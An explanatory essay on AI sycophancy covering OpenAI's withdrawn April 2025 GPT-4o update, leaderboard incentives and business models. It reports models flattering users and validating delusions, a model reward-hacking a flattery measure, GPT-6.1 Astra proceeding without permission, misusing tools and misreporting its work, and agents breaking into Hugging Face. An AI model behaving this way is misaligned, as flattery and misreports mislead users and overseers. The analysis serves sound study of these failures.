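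## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model when OpenAI updated it in April 2025. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Users in an A/B test had liked the update, so OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered people too much.

### Five days in April

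OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began to post screenshots of its replies. In one described by VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT said that a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the assistant praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

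OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to reduce the flattery quickly while engineers prepared a full repair. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

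OpenAI then published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, it blamed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Urging an angry person to act on impulse is manipulation, although nobody at OpenAI had planned it.

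### How several harmless changes added up

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

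Suppose, as an invented example, that training scores each reply by a weighted average of a main signal, which penalises flattery, and a signal based on clicks. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on clicks, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall as long as clicks carry less than a third of the weight. If one change gives clicks 12 per cent of the weight, the frank reply still leads by 0.76 to 0.64. If three changes each shift 12 per cent of the weight from the main signal to clicks, the flattering reply leads by 0.71 to 0.69. The margin is small, but training repeats the comparison many times and pushes the model towards flattery each time.

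OpenAI wrote only that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first account describes feedback from these clicks as a routine part of training, while its second calls the reward signal based on it an addition. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

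### Why the checks approved the update

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test that followed, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

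| Check before launch | What it found |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Safety tests | Good results, but the tests looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred the new version and returned more often |
| Trials by OpenAI's own model designers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

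Research on emotional reliance and on how a model mirrors its user was not yet part of the launch process either. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that work on a sycophancy test was already under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The industry therefore had the technical ability to build the missing test in 2025.

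The A/B test could not have filled this gap, because its averages would have hidden harm to a small group. Later that year, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 70 people in a test of 100,000. Mental health professionals told the *Times* that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. If those people liked having the model agree with them, even a group that large would not have lowered the averages.

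OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, even though some testers felt uneasy about it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had tried the model. His criticism is fair, but the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Designers probably feel uneasy about many changes of tone that turn out to be harmless, and a firm that blocked every release that felt slightly off might release very little. OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts had been wrong before.

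### What people inside the company knew

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

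Both versions could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as a formal objection. If testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI lacked the means to identify the fault, but if they had already named it, the company knew enough to investigate and chose to rely on its metrics instead. The second version rests on anonymous sources, while the first comes from a company explaining its own mistake, so neither is clearly more reliable. In both versions, some staff had doubts and the company gave more weight to users' approval.

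Earlier warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. A company that searched only its complaints would have missed these emails, because the writers were delighted with ChatGPT.

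The measure that favoured HH, the share of users who returned daily or weekly, was also ambiguous. It had become an important measure of success by April 2025, after Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement firm in 2023. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Times* that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is surely true of many users. But in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does show that more use doesn't always mean users are doing well.

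### How much the reversal proves

People who trust the market to correct such faults have good reason to cite this case. Users noticed the flattery at once and knew where it came from, because their assistant had changed overnight. They could compare examples in public, and anyone could repeat a test with a silly business idea. OpenAI reversed the release within days, although the update had passed OpenAI's own tests. The company's explanation of what had gone wrong was detailed enough that Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a technical outage. OpenAI also promised to treat faults in behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

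The complaints may not have represented users in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, whereas the A/B testers had liked it. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said that some users had enjoyed the model's outgoing personality and others had found it off-putting. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures for cancelled subscriptions or for how ratings changed over the weekend. Average ratings may have fallen once people had used the model for longer, or they may have stayed high while a smaller group embarrassed the company. In the second case, OpenAI would have corrected the product to protect its reputation while its usual commercial measures were still favourable.

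Many of the people who exposed the update's flattery were not harmed by it. The user who asked about a "soggy cereal cafe" was mocking the assistant, which replied that the idea "has potential". Someone with a real plan for a cafe might have been pleased by the same reply and told nobody.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, argued that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expected later systems to flatter more skilfully. The version that OpenAI restored offers some evidence for his explanation of why the public noticed.

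That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and compared with HH it probably was. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI chose not to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding, which users valued. GPT-4o remained the default model until August. In the meantime, OpenAI adjusted its system prompt, but it later acknowledged that such instructions have less effect than further training.

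The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died, and some families have sued the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place many of these conversations in the spring and summer of 2025, so the crises continued after the April withdrawal. We cannot tell from their count how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or whether one version was worse than another. People also have such crises without chatbots, and nobody compared these users with similar people who used an assistant less.

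This incident shows that a model can pass a leading company's tests despite its designers' doubts, and that public ridicule can reverse the decision to release it within days. It cannot show how often such faults are caught, because an update whose flattery nobody notices leaves no incident to study. GG is a partial exception, since Altman admitted its fault and it stayed in use. Two updates at one company are far too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that flattery had to go well beyond the level OpenAI's chief executive considered too high before it provoked public outrage.

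### When users wanted the old model back

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI next tried to reduce sycophancy by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages chosen to provoke bad replies, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and a version that reasons for longer before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

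These improvements are large, and they were measured against the version of GPT-4o still in use, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. But the company designed the measure, trained the model on it and reported the results. A model can learn to satisfy such a measure without becoming honest, as the simulated booking assistant did. OpenAI also did not say how common sycophantic replies had been before. If they had made up 10 per cent of GPT-4o's replies, a fall of 69 per cent would leave about 3 per cent, which is still a large number of replies for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

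When the change to GPT-5 in August made the assistant less validating, some customers complained that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers, and it did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026. OpenAI had also given way in April, when users complained that the assistant praised them too much, so complaints can restore a fault as well as remove one.

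The protesters may have missed a familiar voice or a playful style without wanting false praise. They were also not a representative sample of users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using it each week. A small fraction of them could produce a loud protest, and OpenAI would still have to decide whether the protesters were satisfied customers or people who had become dependent on the product.

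Commercial pressure worked in the same direction. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That month Altman also said that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Customers could now choose among personalities, including a "candid" one, which lets people who dislike flattery avoid it. But the users who most need candour may be the least likely to choose it.

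After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI made further changes. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. With that update, OpenAI also introduced tests for emotional reliance, which check whether a model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult prompts, its later voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 for emotional reliance (higher is better), which the company called a slight regression from the previous voice model's 0.88. Emotional reliance is a different fault from sycophancy, though both can leave a user content.

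Published figures for sycophancy itself are harder to find for the newest models. The chapters on safety, health and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for deceiving users and for obeying restrictions, but none for sycophancy, which had its own section in GPT-5's card. OpenAI may have tested for it under another heading. The closest outside evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, which found no clear rise across the industry.

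### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The clearest example of OpenAI holding back a product over its behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its most capable model that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its actions.

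The decision withheld an improvement from customers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent assistant and one that was less likely to exceed its instructions. Customers who want long tasks finished would have noticed the greater persistence immediately. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

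On paper, the decision kept OpenAI's May 2025 promise, which included deception and reliability among the reasons to block a launch. But it is weak evidence about user-pleasing manipulation, for two reasons. First, customers would object to most of these faults as soon as they discovered them. A business whose assistant uses an outside service without permission can see this in its records and has good reason to cancel. Second, OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It had strong reasons to hold back a model with these faults even if it had never made a promise about sycophancy.

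Second, the hard part of the promise was blocking a launch even when users liked the product. None of the reports suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had done well in A/B tests, or that OpenAI overruled its users' preferences. In April 2025, by contrast, the good ratings were the main argument for launching.

Of these faults, misreporting finished work is most like the earlier one. A customer who is told a task is complete is satisfied until she checks it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and released the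 model anyway. The increase may have been small, and a released model need not be perfect on every test, but a report that omits obstacles makes the work look better than it is, and the user may not find out for some time.

Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for shelving the earlier model but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. He was writing about a model that might be dangerous, but his argument applies at least as strongly to flattery, where the company would be giving up a product its customers prefer and outsiders would have little reason to intervene.

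A direct test of the promise would be a model that users preferred in an A/B test but OpenAI held back because it flattered them. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6.1 Astra was such a case. OpenAI could also keep its promise without outsiders knowing, by rejecting a flattering version months before it had a name or release date. It could make such rejections visible by publishing how many versions it had rejected for sycophancy and how those versions had scored with users.

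## Preference leaderboards and the pressure to flatter

OpenAI ran its April 2025 A/B test privately, on its own customers. Companies also compete on public preference leaderboards, which rank models by the votes of website visitors who compare two answers and choose the one they like better. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena, now named Arena. If the site's voters like flattery, companies have a reason to flatter even when their own customers don't demand it.

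### How votes become a rating

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any question, and two models answer it anonymously. She can continue the conversation until she has a favourite. She then votes for one model, calls a tie or marks both as bad, after which the site reveals their names.

Because the models are anonymous, nobody can vote for a brand out of loyalty. But anonymity also removes the restraint of reputation, since a voter who felt cheated by a model last week will not recognise it today. Voters mostly judge short exchanges, with conversations averaging 1.3 turns in the site's early data. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the published votes do not identify voters, so researchers cannot ask them later whether the advice was any good.

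Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a rating, assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings, and finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the site's scale, which resembles the one for chess players, the formula is

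P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is A's rating minus B's. Equal models each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91 per cent. The same formula turned round gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate p:

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a company finds a style of answering that voters slightly prefer, so its model wins 55 per cent of votes against an equally capable rival instead of 50. The new style raises the model's rating by 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. If it helps equally against every opponent, a model that won 70 per cent of votes against a weaker rival will now win 74 per cent. The rating alone cannot show whether the 35 points came from better answers or a more pleasing style.

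### What length, formatting and cheerfulness are worth

LMSYS, the research group then running the site, tried to separate the two in a 2024 post, *Does style matter?*, by adding the style of each answer to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In effect, this gave length and formatting their own ratings, so that each model's rating showed how it would do against a rival whose answers had the same style. Length had the largest estimated effect, about eight times that of the next largest factor, the use of lists. Headings and bold type had smaller effects.

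The table shows how some models' ranks changed. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini was ten places above Claude 3 Opus in the original ranking, but one place below it with style controlled. The top model stayed the same, so style did not determine the whole ranking. LMSYS warns that the corrected ranking may be unfair to some models, because an answer may be long for a good reason, such as setting out the steps of an argument. Style also matters for questions about pictures, where *VisionArena* (2024) attributes the rating of the best open model largely to its style of response.

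In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the analysis. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Cheerful answers usually won, as shown in the table, where the last column converts each win rate into points with the formula above.

| Comparison | Share of votes won by the first answer | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
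| Very positive against positive | 55% | 35 points |
| Positive against neutral | 59% | 60 points |
| Very positive against neutral | 64% | 98 points |
| Very positive against negative | 78% | 223 points |

These gaps overstate the value of cheerfulness, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. When the researchers controlled for length and formatting as well, the estimated advantage of a very positive tone over a neutral one fell by nearly 40%. Emojis had almost no effect. Controlling for all the factors together lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7's rank.

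Tone is only loosely related to flattery. The post's example of a very positive answer opens by calling a question about an actor's dog "very specific and delightful", which is harmless flattery. But the model that sorted the answers was told to judge their tone and ignore the content of the conversation. The site's correction would therefore take points from a warm reply telling the café owner to find a cheaper location, which would count as positive, but not from a calm reply agreeing that her friends are jealous of her, which would count as neutral. Voters don't always want kindness, either. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later copy of the post, notes that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

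### The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta did not release

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena, but the downloadable version was a different model. On 8 April, LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's contests, tightened its policies and added the downloadable model to the ranking.

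By 12 April the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article notes that the gaps between models are often marginal, so the difference in points may be smaller than the rank suggests. AiNews reports that Meta called the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and that the model's name included the word "Experimental".

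The episode is the clearest public case of a company tuning a model to please voters. It does not show how much of the gain came from flattery, since length and formatting also win votes. Outsiders could expose the mismatch quickly because they had the released version to compare. They complained that Meta had advertised the score of a model users could not get. Releasing the experimental version to everyone would have resolved this complaint, but it would also have given users the model tuned to please them.

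### Private tests and published scores

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. The audit, which covered 2 million contests and 243 models, found that companies could test several unnamed variants at once and publish only the score they chose. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclose that Cohere's low share of contests prompted the study.

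Selecting the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because luck makes some scores too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In that part of the leaderboard, a pleasing style worth 35 points might have moved a model up about eight places.

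In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. It also disputed the size of the advantage from private testing. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent simulated figures for this advantage, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena said that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants. Still, it promised that whenever a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

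LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, but lasting gains matter more for flattery. Suppose a company tests 27 identical copies, and the site measures each to within about 20 points. The best copy will score about 20 points too high on average, and fresh votes will remove the excess. Now suppose the 27 variants are equally accurate but differ in charm, so that a typical variant's true rating is 15 points above or below the average. Choosing the top scorer will then gain the company about 25 points that fresh votes will not remove, because voters prefer that variant. LMArena replied that any non-trivial boost must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

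Singh and colleagues also found that companies get unequal amounts of data from the contests, estimating that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 per cent. They then tested whether such data helps by training a model on a mixture of examples. Raising the share from the site from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the preferences of a judge whose choices closely match the voters', but not how much a company would gain from the voters themselves.

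### Why companies want a high rank

None of these studies measures how many customers a higher rank brings. The best evidence that rank matters is that Meta put a score from the site in its launch announcement and the large companies ran many private tests. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment partly by these scores. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the site as influencing funding, launches and publicity.

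The site also now sells its voters' judgements. LMArena (2026) announced in January that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion, and that OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", among other things. According to the investment research firm Sacra, laboratories can pay to test unfinished models on the site's visitors before release. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that the valuation had reached $3.1 billion by October 2026, and that the company said its annualised revenue was $100 million in June.

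Arena therefore depends on income from the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. It publicly rebuked Meta in April 2025, but that was before it launched its paid service in September, so the rebuke is little evidence of how it treats paying customers. More recently it has added an alignment category, which counts faults such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. UA.News does not list flattery among these faults, but its list is incomplete.

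### Whether a higher rank means more flattery

A direct test would be to give many models the same sycophancy evaluation and see whether higher-ranked models do worse. Neither LMArena's analysis of tone nor Singh and colleagues' audit did this. Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to rank higher and differ from older ones in many other ways. Comparing variants of a single model, like the 27 that Meta tested, would show more clearly whether the variants voters preferred also agreed more readily with false claims. Companies have the data to do this.

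The indirect evidence is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the site's voters preferred agreement with unfounded claims about morals or relationships by 23 percentage points. If ties count as half a win for each side, that is a win rate of about 62 per cent, worth about 83 rating points on such questions. But if these questions make up only 5 per cent of contests, always giving the more agreeable reply to them adds only about 4 points to a model's overall rating. A cheerful tone can help on nearly every question, so the ranking gives a company much more reason to make its model sound enthusiastic than to make it side with users in their quarrels.

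The small effect on the overall rating offers little protection when a model is trained on individual votes, because the model can learn to agree with users on personal questions while staying accurate on mathematics. Williams and colleagues' assistant similarly singled out gullible users.

If competition for rank were making assistants steadily more sycophantic, surveys of many models over time should show an increase, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise. Pairwise voting could explain this without any change in voters' taste, because a vote records only which of two answers the voter preferred. If both models flatter the café owner equally, neither gains an advantage. Developers therefore have a reason to keep up with their rivals' flattery, but the votes don't show how much less candid all the models have become.

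### What voters and specialist boards get right

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. The criticism about long tasks is fair for a site where most conversations last one or two turns, but the claim about persuasiveness is too strong, because voters do punish errors.

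Chiang and colleagues tested this by having graduate students judge 160 sampled contests without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Ordinary voters agreed with the students 73 to 83 per cent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

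Those oversights narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's measured lead over the much weaker Llama-2-13B. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81 per cent of the time, while the two students preferred it 87 and 89 per cent of the time. By the formula, careless voting shrank a lead of at least 329 points to about 254. The sample is small, but the effect is in the expected direction. If voters miss some of the difference in accuracy but notice all of the difference in style, style gains influence over the ranking. Style should gain the most influence when the leading models are compared, because their answers are closest in quality, but the students did not compare models of that kind.

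Other evidence suggests that voters mostly want competent answers. In a draft paper on the demand for language models, the economist Elhadi Caoui attributes 61 per cent of the average user's estimated gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71 per cent for coding. Voters have also become harder to please. In a study of 1.2 million votes, described in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*), Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng followed pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. People who tire of mediocre answers may also tire of praise. However, the researchers did not ask why voters objected, and marking both answers as bad does not tell either company what was wrong.

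Specialist boards should reduce the influence of style further. A lawyer, for example, is less likely than a layperson to be impressed by a confident description of a nonexistent case. The site has separate rankings for experts, and TechCrunch reported in 2026 that Claude led those for law and medicine. For longer tasks, the site's Agent Mode uses signals other than votes, such as whether the task succeeded and whether the user had to correct the model. Sacra counts more than 160,000 such tasks in one week. If an agent praises a user's spreadsheet and then breaks it, there will be evidence of the failure even if the user liked the praise.

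These boards work best where somebody can check the answer. When someone asks whether to leave her husband, there is no task log to check, and an expert reading the exchange would know only her side of the marriage. The expert could still notice that a reply never considered the husband's point of view, which was the omission Cheng and colleagues found in approving replies. A board for personal advice could ask a panel of counsellors to judge whether replies consider the other person's point of view, and publish the results beside the popular vote. Companies could then see how many points their models gained from replies that left it out.

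## How subscriptions, advertising and business customers change the incentive

A high leaderboard ranking brings a company publicity, but its income comes from subscribers, advertisers and businesses. These customers pay for different things, so flattery that loses money under one business model can make money under another.

### What each payment rewards

Most subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while every reply uses some of the company's computing power. The company wants a subscriber to renew, but it earns nothing extra by keeping her talking. Advertisers pay for attention or sales, so longer use gives the company more chances to earn.

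An invented example shows how subscriptions and advertising create different incentives. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has 300 conversations that cost 2 cents each to run, so the company keeps $14. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, she stays for 20 months on average and brings in $280. A more flattering version cuts cancellations to 4 per cent, so she stays for 25 months, but she also has 50 per cent more conversations. The company then keeps $11 a month, or $275 in all, which is $5 less. Suppose instead that she pays nothing and advertisers pay an average of 3 cents per conversation, leaving 1 cent after running costs. The company then keeps $3 a month for 20 months with the ordinary version, or $60, and $4.50 a month for 25 months with the flattering one, or about $113.

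A company that charges a flat fee can still profit from flattery. If the flattering version increased the subscriber's use by only a tenth, she would be worth $335 instead of $280. Subscriptions reward flattery that keeps customers subscribed without making them use the product much more, and praising a café plan takes no more computing power than criticising it.

| Who pays | What earns the company more | What the payer is likely to punish |
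|---|---|---|
| A subscriber on a flat fee | Another month's renewal | Faults she notices |
| An advertiser | More ads seen, clicked or followed by a purchase | Ads that do not sell |
| The user of a companion app | Attachment to the character | Changes to the character |
| A business that uses the assistant for its own work | More work that passes the business's checks | Errors its staff can find |
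| A business that uses the assistant to talk to customers | More sales | Lost sales |

The last two rows differ because the buyer in the first of them is harmed by bad answers. An accountancy firm that buys an assistant to check invoices loses money when the totals are wrong. A shop that buys one to talk to shoppers may be pleased if it persuades them to buy things they don't need. OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

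### The argument that competition favours reliability

The philosopher Dan Williams, who had no part in his namesake's simulated-user experiment, is more hopeful about these incentives. In his March 2026 essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", he argues that companies competing for business and general users have to make their models reliable, a pressure that social media companies did not face. He expects chatbots to draw people's beliefs together, towards evidence and expertise, whereas social media drove them apart. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts scientifically and explain them to the public. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) also argues that AI companies have an economic incentive to be accurate.

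The argument rests on what the companies sell. A social media company sells the attention users give to other people's posts, and a false post can hold attention as well as a true one, whereas an AI company sells its own answers. If a bank stops paying because the answers are wrong, the AI company has a reason to improve the model, which would benefit everyone else who uses it.

Business customers seem willing to switch providers. Fortune (2025) cited an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market had fallen to 27 per cent while that of Google's Gemini had risen to 21. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business sales, as summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Competition can also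 make a company put quality ahead of other income. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff that OpenAI would delay its advertising plans to improve ChatGPT, but the company announced its first ads about six weeks later.

But a model can be reliable on the tasks that business customers check and still flatter users about their private lives. A bank may test an assistant on contracts and code, but it has no reason to test what the assistant tells a clerk about her marriage. The experiment with simulated users showed that training can produce this split. A company can also give its consumer product a different personality from its business product.

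Williams' point about expertise applies best to subjects that have experts. An assistant may well correct a user's mistaken belief about vaccines, but there is no expert consensus on whether her sister treated her unfairly. The same assistant could leave her wrongly certain about how her sister treated her.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can make a model less accurate, which helps Williams' case, because a company that trained one model to charm consumers might lose business customers. But this restraint works only if somebody notices the errors, and it doesn't change the signals from consumers. Anthropic has done well with businesses, yet users' thumbs-up ratings of Claude still favoured the riskier conversations.

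### How ChatGPT came to carry advertisements

OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to sell advertising. Altman once called it a "last resort", and in 2024 described combining ads with AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring*. By April 2025, leaked internal forecasts projected income from free users of $1 billion in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) set out five principles. Advertising would support the company's mission of making AI widely available. Ads would not influence answers, and advertisers would not see conversations. Users could turn off personalisation or pay for a version without ads. Finally, the company would put users' trust and experience before revenue, and under this principle it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also said it would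 show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), so the ads in effect pay for the computing needed for the extra messages.

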